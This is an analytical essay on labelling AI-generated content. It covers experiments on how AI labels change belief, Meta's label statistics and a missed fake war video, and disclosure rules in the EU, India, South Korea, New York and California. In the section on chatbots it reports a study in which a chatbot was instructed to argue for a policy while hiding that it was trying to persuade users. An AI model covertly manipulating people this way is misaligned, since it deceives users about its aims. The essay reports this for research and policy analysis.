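The fall in belief in correct content is the better-supported half of the finding because it is consistent with the American and British results. In two earlier experiments on 4,034 Americans, Pennycook (2022) and three co-authors also found that people were more likely to reject true headlines credited to AI than those credited to a human.

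The rise in belief in false posts conflicts with most other evidence. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered belief in false headlines as much as in true ones. In experiments by Höltervennhoff, Wittenberg and their colleagues, the labels also lowered belief in false or misleading posts with AI images.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. The word "detected" in the notice may have suggested that some system had checked the post, which "AI-generated" alone does not. The wording of individual posts could also have affected the result. If the eight posts were split evenly between true and false, labelled and unlabelled, each person saw only two of each combination, so one unusually persuasive rumour could have had a large influence.

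Lin and Zhang's result is a good reason not to assume that an AI label always works as a warning, particularly for health claims and among people who trust machines, but it doesn't yet justify expecting labels to help misinformation in general. Repeating the experiment with the same posts in China and Europe, and with both "detected" and plain "AI-generated" labels, would show whether the location or the label wording affects the result.

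### Is lower trust the aim?

Supporters of disclosure can reply that labels are meant to lower belief. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a health article should be more careful with it, so calling the drop in belief a harm assumes that the earlier level of trust was right. Altay and Gilardi accept that scepticism may be beneficial where much of the information is poor, but they see it as a risk where most of it is good.

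Their participants also seemed to want this effect. In the first experiment, 62.3% expected AI labels to make headlines seem less true to them, but a large majority favoured labelling AI-generated news. People may reasonably want a label that makes them more cautious.

Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on how often the labelled content is false. Suppose a health forum's AI-written posts are true 40% of the time, but readers believe them 60% of the time. A label that lowers belief brings readers closer to the right level of trust. If the posts are true 90% of the time, the same label makes readers' judgement worse. In either case, a label that lowers belief in true and false posts equally does not help readers tell them apart.

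The experiments could not settle whether labels help or mislead readers on real feeds, because the researchers chose how much of the content was false. Altay and Gilardi made half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones false, so a label gave no information about truth, and readers were mistaken to let it change whether they believed a headline. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, disbelief was always right. Real feeds differ from both, and the share of AI content that is false probably varies between a newspaper's website and an anonymous account posting war videos.

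It also matters what a label makes people doubt. If AI invented a picture of a flood, the label should make people doubt that the flood happened. That doubt is a mistake when AI has removed a speck from a photograph of a real flood. When a true report is illustrated with an invented picture, people should distrust the picture but not the report. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants did not reliably separate the two.

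The reply fails when readers doubt a text because they misunderstand its label. Altay and Gilardi's participants became sceptical because they thought AI had worked unsupervised, and their scepticism largely disappeared when they learned that a journalist had written or directed the work. A publisher who checks an AI draft carefully can therefore lose trust because readers wrongly assume that nobody supervised the AI.

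A news site that admits to using AI for its summaries loses credibility, while a rival that hides the same practice does not. Even if some extra scepticism about AI text would be healthy, applying it only to honest publishers gives the others a reason to stay silent.

### Do people stop noticing labels?

Web designers use the term "banner blindness" for people's habit of overlooking anything on a page that resembles an advertisement. People could come to overlook AI labels in the same way, but there is little direct evidence of this. A proper test would follow the same people for weeks or months, vary how many labels they saw, and check whether they noticed each one. The experiments on AI headlines and articles took place in single sittings, and Altay and Gilardi's first one lasted a median of six minutes. Wang and colleagues list single exposure as a limitation of their study and note that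 repeated labels may have different effects.

The largest set of figures comes from Meta. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted how often its apps displayed the "AI info" label on posts other than ads, and how often users interacted with it, such as by clicking to learn more.

| Platform | Times the label appeared | User actions | Actions per 100,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 6 |
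| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 7 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 320 |

Hardly anyone clicked the labels, but a label counts as viewed in these figures whenever an app displays it, even if nobody looks at it, and people can understand "AI info" without clicking. The figures also cover only one month, five months after the labels began, so they cannot show whether interest was falling.

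Labels were by far the rarest on Threads, and its users reacted to them roughly 50 times as often as users of Facebook or Instagram. This is consistent with frequent labels losing their effect, but Threads also carries mostly text and was a newer service with different users, and any of these could explain the gap. Monthly figures for each platform, published as the number of labels grew, would be much better evidence.

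Wang and colleagues' study offers a clue about a related kind of fatigue, in which people notice a label but no longer care. Half of the participants read a short, neutral note about generative AI and its use in news before they read the article. The estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points for these participants and 0.24 for the others. The researchers suggest that the note made AI seem normal and the label less surprising.

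At the time, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. As people become familiar with AI, labels may reduce their belief in accurate AI content less, even if the labels don't change. For the same reason, labels may also do less to make people cautious about fakes, such as an AI-generated war video.

### Fewer labels and more missed cases

A narrow labelling rule based on appearance reduces all these problems to some extent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts made with help from AI, 600 are real photographs with minor retouching, 250 are cartoons and dragons, and 150 are realistic scenes that never happened. A platform that labelled every use of AI would put 850 of its 1,000 labels on posts that mislead nobody. A platform that labelled only the realistic scenes would use 150 labels. The retouched photographs would keep their credibility, and people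 would see labels rarely enough that they might still notice them.

Even with a narrow trigger, an accurate report with a realistic AI illustration would carry a label, so labels would still reduce belief in some true content. A person or an automated system also has to separate the 150 scenes from the other 850 posts. If the platform mistakes 30 of the scenes for retouched photographs, those 30 appear without a label to people who may have learned to treat a missing label as reassuring.

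Meta's experience during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 shows how such a miss can happen. Besides "AI info", the company has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for content that creates a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. The first requires reliable signs that the content was digitally created or altered, and the second requires reliable signs that this was done with AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can add either label, after a person has reviewed the content.

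Two days into the war, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, captioned as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board, six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. Another system sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never reviewed it because they receive more than they can check.

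The video received neither a broad nor a narrow label. Meta could add "AI info" automatically only to still images, so a video needed a declaration from the person who posted it, and this one had none. Nobody passed it to the teams that apply the high-risk labels. When those teams looked at it, after the Board had taken up the case, they decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

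The Board concluded that this video should have had a "High Risk AI" label, so the definition was broad enough to cover it. The label was missing because of the work that a narrow definition requires. People who understood the context had to judge whether the video could deceive the public about a war, and Meta had not directed any of them to it. Several commenters under the post had already pointed out that AI had made the video.

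The Board wants Meta to apply its high-risk labels much more often and to give automated systems clearer routes for passing content to reviewers. Meta would then label more videos like the one from Haifa, but also more genuine footage by mistake. If an AI label lowers belief in true and false items by about the same amount, as in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the right number of labels depends on how many items of each kind receive one and how much harm each mistake does. An unneeded label on a holiday photograph makes its owner somewhat less credible, but one on a genuine recording of a bombing could make the people witnesses are trying to reach doubt them. A platform that labels more readily during a war therefore also needs a fast way to correct its mistakes.

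## Rules that combine the two standards

Most laws, like Meta's labelling policy, use both standards, and their effect depends on how lawmakers combine them. A law can require people to disclose AI involvement only if AI made the content *and* it appears authentic. Or it can impose two separate duties, to put a hidden mark on everything AI makes and a visible label only on content that could mislead people.

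### One duty with two conditions

The EU's definition of a deep fake is the model for a disclosure duty that applies only when content was generated or manipulated with AI and would falsely appear authentic. The AI flood in Meishan meets both conditions, but the dragon and the posed drownings do not.

A rule that requires disclosure only when content both looks authentic and was made with AI produces few labels, and those labels are accurate because ordinary camera footage never has to be marked as AI. But the rule doesn't cover deception carried out without AI, such as a video of an actor impersonating a minister with a wig and an imitated accent.

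A combined rule also requires an authority to prove both that AI was involved and that the content falsely appears authentic. Suppose it investigates 100 unlabelled deep fakes and can prove AI involvement in 70 of them and false appearance in 80. If the two outcomes are independent, it can prove both in 56 cases. The real figure could be lower, because the fakes that look most authentic tend to contain the fewest visible traces of AI.

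### A mark on everything and a label on some

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes AI involvement easier to prove by separately requiring providers to mark AI output. If the provider's mark survives in an unlabelled fake, the authority already has evidence that AI was involved and only has to argue about how the content appears.

| Content | One duty with two conditions | Mark on all AI content, label on deceptive AI content |
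|---|---|---|
| AI flood in a real park | Label | Mark and label |
| AI-drawn dragon | Nothing | Mark |
| Staged drownings; old storm video with a new date | Nothing | Nothing |
| Security-camera footage of a real flood | Nothing | Nothing |

The extra layer lets anyone who checks find out that AI drew the dragon, without putting a notice on the picture, but it does not address the drownings.

In the EU, the two requirements apply to different parties, and neither party is responsible for the other's failure. The European Commission does not let deployers rely on the provider's mark, so a publisher has to label a deep fake whether or not the provider marked it. A provider whose marks work has met its obligation even if no publisher adds a label. Providers may add visible labels to help deployers, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

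The Act also does not require anyone to label content because it carries a mark, or require platforms to check uploads for marks, as China's and California's rules do.

A platform that automatically labels every image carrying an AI mark can label too many, because marking and labelling have different thresholds. If a company uses AI to remove a passer-by from the background of a picture, the European Commission accepts that the change may be too minor to create a deep fake, yet the tool's provider may have marked the result. Meta applied labels too broadly in this way to retouched photographs in 2024.

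### What the EU's label looks like

Companies that use AI can sign the half of the Code of Practice that sets out how to label deep fakes. Bontcheva and colleagues designed the label around the capital letters "AI". Signatories can use a free EU icon or design their own to the same specifications.

The icon has three versions, one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one with only the letters. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed all the trial designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage signatories to add such a word or to state what AI changed. A deployer may therefore put the same two letters on a wholly invented scene and on a real video with one altered face. This should cause less confusion than Meta's "AI info" label did, because most light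 retouching does not require a label.

The placement rules are stricter. People must be able to see the label without clicking or searching, and for long enough to notice it. The label must be part of the picture, or appear to be, for instance in the top right corner. The platform labels that appear only in a post's description would not meet this commitment.

A video needs the label at the start, after every interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. Bontcheva and colleagues included the repetition because viewers join live streams late and share clips and screenshots. For audio, signatories begin with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. Companies have more freedom with videos that only their staff will see. The company with the realistic avatar of its chief executive could show employees a notice on the screen or in the room before the video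 starts.

Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label tells people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Many people will probably still take it as a warning that the content may be false, as many participants did in the experiments on AI labels.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the deployers' half of the code, according to the European Commission. They include advertising agencies such as Dentsu and several McCann offices, as well as Getty Images and a number of news sites. These organisations have reputations to protect, so the code will mostly improve labels that they would have added anyway in some form. It can do little about anonymous accounts that post fake war footage.

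### The lighter duty for art and satire

Article 50(4) relaxes the duty for deep fakes that are part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer still has to disclose them, but in a way that doesn't interfere with the work, as a label on screen throughout a film would.

The European Commission lists several works that qualify:

- a film or trailer with a de-aged actor or a digital replica of a dead one
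- an AI-altered picture that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock the politician's decisions
- game imagery that simulates real people
- AI music that resembles the style of an existing artist

The music example stretches the definition of a deep fake, since a style is not obviously a person, object, place, entity or event.

Other examples use the same techniques but do not qualify for the lighter duty. In one, simulated shoppers demonstrate a product in the style of a teleshopping channel, and in another, a realistic synthetic influencer does nothing but test a sponsored product. A fabricated picture of celebrities at an event they never attended also doesn't qualify if it has no artistic or satirical purpose. The purpose has to be plain to the audience, so a company can't claim the lighter duty just because it calls its advertisement creative. Some advertisements may still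 qualify, because the European Commission judges them case by case.

Signatories of the code must still label such works with the letters "AI", but they may put the label beside the video instead of on it. Bontcheva and colleagues accept a notice in the leaflet or on the entrance ticket for an exhibition or cinema, or on a disc's packaging. They also mention end credits, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that people learn of the deep fake no later than their first exposure to it.

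This flexibility causes a problem when part of a work is shown elsewhere. If someone posts a film scene that includes a replica of a dead actor, viewers won't see the disclosure printed on the ticket. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to work with distributors to keep the disclosure attached, but do not require it. The lighter duty also gives filmmakers no rights over the people they imitate, and the European Commission still expects them to respect data protection and intellectual property law.

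### India

India's rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, apply to images, sound and video that meet two conditions, according to *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The content must have been "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource". It must also appear "real, authentic or true" and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality.

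This duty has two conditions, but the one about production hardly limits it, because using any software satisfies it. Even a splice made by hand in an editing program could count. *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India* (Kumar, 2026) describes the test as "perceptual, not technical". The dragon needs no label. An unaltered film of posed drownings doesn't need one either, because no computer made or changed what it shows.

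The old Shanghai storm video is a harder case because someone had re-edited it. Routine editing is exempt only if it does not distort the "substance, context or meaning" of the original, according to the ministry's answers in Outlook Money's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026). A regulator could argue that an edit that hides the date distorts the context. That argument would fail if the user had changed only the caption.

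India also treats the worst cases differently from the EU. Platforms must not let people generate or share content that falsely depicts a person or real event through deceptive misrepresentation, so the flood in Meishan might have to be removed even if labelled. Labels are for realistic content that remains lawful, such as an openly fictional scene. Every labelled item must also have permanent metadata where this is technically feasible, so in India the mark and the label cover the same content, whereas the EU requires marks on a much larger set of content.

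The duty falls on platforms and on services that generate content. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and add the label. Nishith Desai Associates warn that platforms may label too much to protect themselves, until users stop noticing the labels, and that people will disagree about whether satire and re-enactments look real. The government dropped its earlier proposal that labels fill at least 10% of a picture. In April 2026 it proposed that labels stay visible for the whole duration of the content, according to Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026).

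### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. Like the EU's law, it has two layers. Article 31(2) requires a label on anything generative AI produces. For sound, images and video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" (translation by the law firm Shin & Kim), Article 31(3) also requires a notice that people can clearly recognise.

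Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) instead describes the stricter duty as covering content that is hard to distinguish from *human-created* content. On that reading, a dragon in a convincing watercolour style would need the clear notice, because people might think an artist had painted it. On Shin & Kim's reading, it would need only the general label, since nobody mistakes a dragon for reality. The second reading fits the government's guidelines better. According to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the guidelines require a label that humans can recognise on content that risks social confusion, such as deepfakes.

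Both duties fall on businesses that offer AI products and services. Korean law therefore avoids the EU's gap between provider and deployer, but it leaves the judgement about appearance to a company that may not know how customers will use a picture. A company that offers an image generator can detect that a picture looks like a photograph, but it cannot foresee that a customer will post it under the name of a real park.

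### New York

New York's law applies only to advertisements that use a "synthetic performer", which advertisers must conspicuously disclose. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as a digital asset, made with generative AI "or a software algorithm", that is meant to give the impression of a human performance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026).

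New York's act also applies only if the performer is not recognisable as any real person. An ad therefore needs a disclosure if an invented woman praises a face cream, but not if an AI copy of a famous actress does. This can seem backwards to readers used to the EU's rule, which covers both cases. The act does not change New York's other statutes on the use of real people's names, images and voices.

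The law firm Croke Fairchild stresses in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that the presence of a synthetic performer triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. Appearance still matters, but the duty depends on the impression the maker intended, so no one has to predict how an audience will react. Because an advertiser knows its own intention, the rule is fairly predictable.

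Advertisers are liable only if they have "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. A company that buys a finished clip without asking how the agency made it may escape liability, which gives it a reason not to ask. The penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones are also small compared with the cost of most campaigns. The act exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only to translate a human performer's speech, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the performer appears in the same way in the work.

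| Law | How the content was made | How it appears | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | By AI | Irrelevant, except for edits | Provider |
| EU, Article 50(4) | By AI | Falsely authentic or truthful | Deployer |
| India | With any computer resource | Indistinguishable from a real person or event | Platforms and generation services |
| South Korea, Article 31(2) | By generative AI | Irrelevant | AI business |
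| South Korea, Article 31(3) | By AI | Hard to distinguish from reality | AI business |
| New York | By generative AI or a software algorithm | Intended to look like a human performance | Advertiser who knows |

### Which mistakes to accept

All of these laws will lead to some mistakes, and lawmakers choose which kind. If disclosure depends on how content was made, some disclosures will be unnecessary, such as a notice on an AI-generated picture of a dragon. If it depends on how content appears, someone has to judge each item and will sometimes require an unnecessary disclosure or miss a needed one.

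It matters who that person is. A deployer in the EU knows the caption and the intended audience, but would usually prefer a picture without a label. An Indian platform sees the post in context and has no stake in how the picture looks, but it has to judge a huge number of posts and risks losing its legal protection if it knowingly lets unlabelled content through. The developer of a generator makes one decision for all its output, which is simple and consistent only if the rule ignores context.

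Regulators need something they can check, such as a missing mark or the look of a video. New York's act is harder to enforce because an offence depends on both the maker's intention and the advertiser's knowledge, although these conditions also make the rule predictable for advertisers.

The best argument for the layered design is that it uses each standard where its mistakes do the least harm. Marks can be required on everything made with AI because an unnecessary mark, such as one on a picture of a dragon, is invisible and puts almost no burden on the illustrator. Labels are better limited to content that could pass as real, since unnecessary ones can make people doubt a true report or stop noticing labels.

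The weakness of this argument is that few people ever check for a mark. Ordinary viewers depend on the label, which has the same two conditions and relies on the deployer's honesty. Platforms could solve much of this problem by using marks to decide which uploads need a judgement about appearance. Anyone uploading a marked file would have to say whether viewers could take it for real, and staff could review doubtful answers when a post spreads quickly. The dragon would pass without a label and the platform would not have to examine every upload, but it would still miss unmarked fakes.

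### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment also restricts US lawmakers' power to make people say things, though courts are more lenient about advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement served to prevent deception. Such a requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

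A label stating origin fits that description more easily than one stating that content misleads. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld labels naming the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. "AI-generated" also describes how something was made, and evidence can show whether it is true. Calling content misleading requires judging what viewers will believe and whether they would be wrong. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges reasoned that the reports would force companies to express opinions on contested questions.

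Even a statement of origin can be open to legal challenge. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a dispute about notices on mobile phone radiation, the court upheld the notice but accepted that a literally true statement can be misleading and therefore not purely factual. A "Made with AI" label under a lightly retouched wedding photograph could fail for that reason. A photographer who sued would have useful evidence in Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything.

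The state also needs a good reason to require the statement. Vermont once required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), an appeals court blocked the law because consumers' curiosity about production methods was not a strong enough interest. A state that required visible labels on every AI-generated dragon could meet the same objection. It would do better to require the label only where people might be deceived.

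US law thus favours the combination in the EU's label duty, which is triggered by deception and requires a label stating the content's origin. New York's law comes close, and it applies to advertising, where courts are most lenient, but its stated justification is weak. The law firm MSK quotes the bill's sponsors as arguing that synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative", which has little to do with advertisements for products such as face cream. The state could make a better case by pointing to what shoppers assume about the people who recommend products.

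The "purely factual" argument is much weaker outside advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of earlier collections had reached the charities. The information was factual, but the Court treated the fundraisers' appeals as fully protected speech and applied a much stricter test. Political videos have at least as much protection as those appeals.

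AB 2839, a 2024 California election law, restricted digitally created or altered election content that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, whether or not AI had made it. Satirists could publish such content if they labeled it as manipulated for satire or parody, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued almost immediately.

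In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that the required text would fill the whole screen of a video like Kohls's and drown out the joke, but he left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content. He struck the law down in August 2025. The ruling suggests that rules requiring oversized labels or broadly restricting political speech risk being struck down, but it leaves open whether a small "AI" icon, or a notice beside the video like the one the EU accepts for satire, would survive.

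Minnesota went further than California and made some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while a lawsuit continued, without deciding whether it violated free-speech rights. The judge found that Kohls, again a plaintiff, was not at risk of prosecution for openly labelled parodies, and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

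Kumar expects that someone may also challenge India's mandatory labels as compelled speech, and thinks courts could uphold them as a measure against deception. The exemptions for routine editing and good-faith documents would help the government defend the labels, because the requirement could otherwise cover nearly all digital content.

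## Text, chatbots and agents

India's labelling rules and the EU's rules on deep fakes both leave out text, which is poorly suited to rules based on appearance. People tend to assume that a camera recorded the scene in a realistic picture, so an AI picture can mislead them about the world. They make no similar assumption about prose. Speechwriters wrote ministers' speeches and newspapers reprinted press releases long before chatbots existed, and a notice about a swimming pool looks the same whether a press officer or a program wrote it.

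Gallegos and colleagues showed some Americans an AI-written policy argument without naming an author. Of these readers, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. A regulator asking whether the text falsely appeared human-written would have no clear answer.

What readers learn from a text's origin also depends on the kind of text. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity or enjoyment, but participants thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write. Authorship matters more for an apology because people treat the wording as evidence about the sender. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people learn less about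 a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted.

Authorship is often mixed as well. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a classifier called Pangram flagged 9.1% of 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Some flags may be wrong, and even a correct one does not show how much a journalist changed or checked.

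### The EU's duty for published text

A separate rule in Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty is based on provenance, since it applies whether or not readers would take the text for human work, but it is limited by the text's audience and subject.

The European Commission treats text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. This excludes private letters, staff newsletters and small messaging groups. For disclosure to be required, the text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that matters to society, such as politics, public services, health or the environment.

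The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper's report on a council decision and a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media. It doesn't cover a fantasy novel, or advertising copy unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability. A chatbot's news summary needs no label if only the reader who asked for it sees it, but the rule would cover the same words if a newspaper published them.

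The rule applies when the text is published, so a company that generated an article in July 2026 and published it in September had to label it. A deep fake made in July, by contrast, needs no label.

Translation tools don't have to mark their output, but this label duty may still apply to publishers who use them. The European Commission lists an AI-supported translation of an article among the texts exempt from the label because a person has reviewed them. This implies that a publisher has to label an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest.

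### A responsible person instead of a label

The label is unnecessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission interprets the first condition strictly. Reviewers need relevant knowledge and must examine the substance of the text, at a minimum by checking the facts. Under editorial control, a responsible editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting grammar, having an editorial policy or using another AI system as the reviewer is not enough. For the second condition, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their contact details easily.

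Under this exemption, whether a text needs a label depends on who takes responsibility for it, rather than on how it appears or how it was made. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has checked it, but a website that publishes the same article unchecked must label it. An unlabelled article in the EU may therefore have been written by AI, and in practice a label means something closer to "nobody checked this" than to "AI wrote this".

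Deep fakes have no such exemption, and the difference makes sense. If an editor checks a written claim that the pool will close in May, the claim is as reliable as if a reporter had written it. But people treat a realistic picture of the closed pool as evidence in itself, and an editor's approval doesn't make an invented scene a record of a real one.

The exemption doesn't serve readers who want to know about AI use for other reasons, such as distrust of AI companies or a wish to support human journalists. But readers tend to assume that "AI-generated" text had no human supervision, so a label on a carefully checked article would mislead many of them about the checking, which matters more than AI use for deciding whether to believe the article.

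Publishers may still disclose more than the law requires. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of how readers respond to such disclosures, tested a notice explaining that AI drafted much of the article and human editors reviewed the final version. EU law would not require a notice on that article if the review was thorough.

The exemption removes only the labelling requirement. The provider of the AI system still has to watermark text long enough to carry a mark, so a detector might identify an unlabelled newspaper article as AI-generated even though the newspaper followed the law.

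### An AI draft with a light check

Suppose a local news site uses AI to draft an article about the council's decision to close the swimming pool. The site names an editor who is responsible for everything it publishes, so whether the article needs a label depends on its review.

| What happens to the AI draft | Does the site have to label it? |
|---|---|
| The editor corrects two typos and changes the headline | Yes |
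| The editor confirms the date and repair costs with the council and deletes an unsupported sentence | No |
| The editor checks the same facts, finds no mistakes and changes nothing | No |
| A second AI program checks the facts and the editor corrects the grammar | Yes |
| The editor checks everything, then AI substantially rewrites the article for the site's app | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version |

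In the third row, the published article is identical to the AI's draft, so neither a watermark nor a classifier could show whether anyone had read it before publication. An authority would need evidence of the editor's work, such as emails to the council.

The Code of Practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires little of that evidence. It asks signatories without established editorial procedures to describe their review process and who is assigned to it, but not to document the review of individual articles. Media companies that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. The European Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, so an authority may see a convincing policy without knowing whether anyone checked the article about the pool.

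The number of articles a publisher releases would sometimes reveal careless review. If a site's only editor approves 300 articles in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds on average, which is too little to check the facts. Errors would reveal it in other cases. For example, a wrong closing date suggests that nobody called the council. Authorities will find it much harder to detect careless review when the article happens to be right.

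Leaving an accurate article unlabeled may be tolerable, because it does little harm. The bigger risk is that publishers will be tempted to claim reviews that never took place, because labels reduce credibility. Keeping a short record of who checked each article and when would make such claims riskier, even if the record stayed private. This would take a small newsroom a few seconds per article.

### Does disclosure make AI text less persuasive?

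An editor's check can catch false statements, but AI text can also influence people with accurate ones. Labels did not reduce that influence in an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. In July 2024, participants rated their support for one of four policy proposals from 0 to 100, read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated their support again. The researchers told participants that the message came from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or did not name an author.

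The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Support in the AI-label group differed from support in the no-label group by 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. Any reduction in persuasion from the label was probably less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those told that AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, so people had not simply ignored the labels.

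These results are good evidence that an AI label won't protect people from a well-argued message on an unfamiliar subject. They say less about other kinds of message:

- Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors before the experiment, so it does not show how labels affect persuasive falsehoods.
- The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh without knowing the author. A label might matter more for a fabricated personal story, such as a patient's account of a dangerous medicine, because the story loses its value as evidence if the patient does not exist.
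- The label described the author as an *expert* AI model. That may explain why it did not lower perceived accuracy, whereas the plainer notice that Wang and colleagues tested did.

The result also doesn't mean that disclosure failed, since someone who finds an argument sound has no obvious reason to reject it after learning that AI wrote it. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), accepts that labels may help people make informed choices, but recommends that policymakers also consider teaching media literacy and reducing the reach of some AI content.

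Unlike a single message, a chatbot can respond to each of a reader's objections. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent card and a banner with the EU's "AI-generated" label. The third also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

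| What participants saw | Average change in support, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no measurable effect, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98–99% recognised this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Disclosing the instructions given to the chatbot halved its effect.

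Part of that reduction may come from participants learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim, an instruction an honest campaign would not have given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate this effect from the effect of disclosing the aim itself. They also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and participants had to stay for at least two exchanges. In real life, people might leave as soon as they saw the card, or stop reading such cards after seeing many of them.

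Even so, the experiment identifies information that neither standard covers, namely that a campaign is using the conversation to try to change the user's mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign could misstate its purpose.

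### When a chatbot has to identify itself

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, but they differ on whether to require a notice of AI involvement that most users don't need.

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires an operator to give a clear notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Before this late addition, the bill required a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, regardless of what users believed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The legislature kept a stricter rule for users the operator knows to be minors, who must always be told that they are talking to AI and, by default, reminded every three hours.

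*Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), a section of New York's business law, requires operators to tell all users at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though operators need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

| | When a notice is due | Reminders | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
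| EU, Article 50(1) | Always, unless the AI is obvious | In riskier settings | AI Office and national authorities |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | Civil claims possible |
| New York | Always | Every three hours | Attorney general |

New York's rule is much easier to enforce. An inspector can open the app, talk for a little over three hours and see whether both notices appear. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue. But as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes, the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, so an operator could argue that an hour's pause restarts the three-hour count.

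A California claimant would have to prove what a reasonable person would believe. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law does not clarify how to apply that test, and the risk of claims may lead companies to be cautious. Many operators may therefore show the notice even when the test might not require it.

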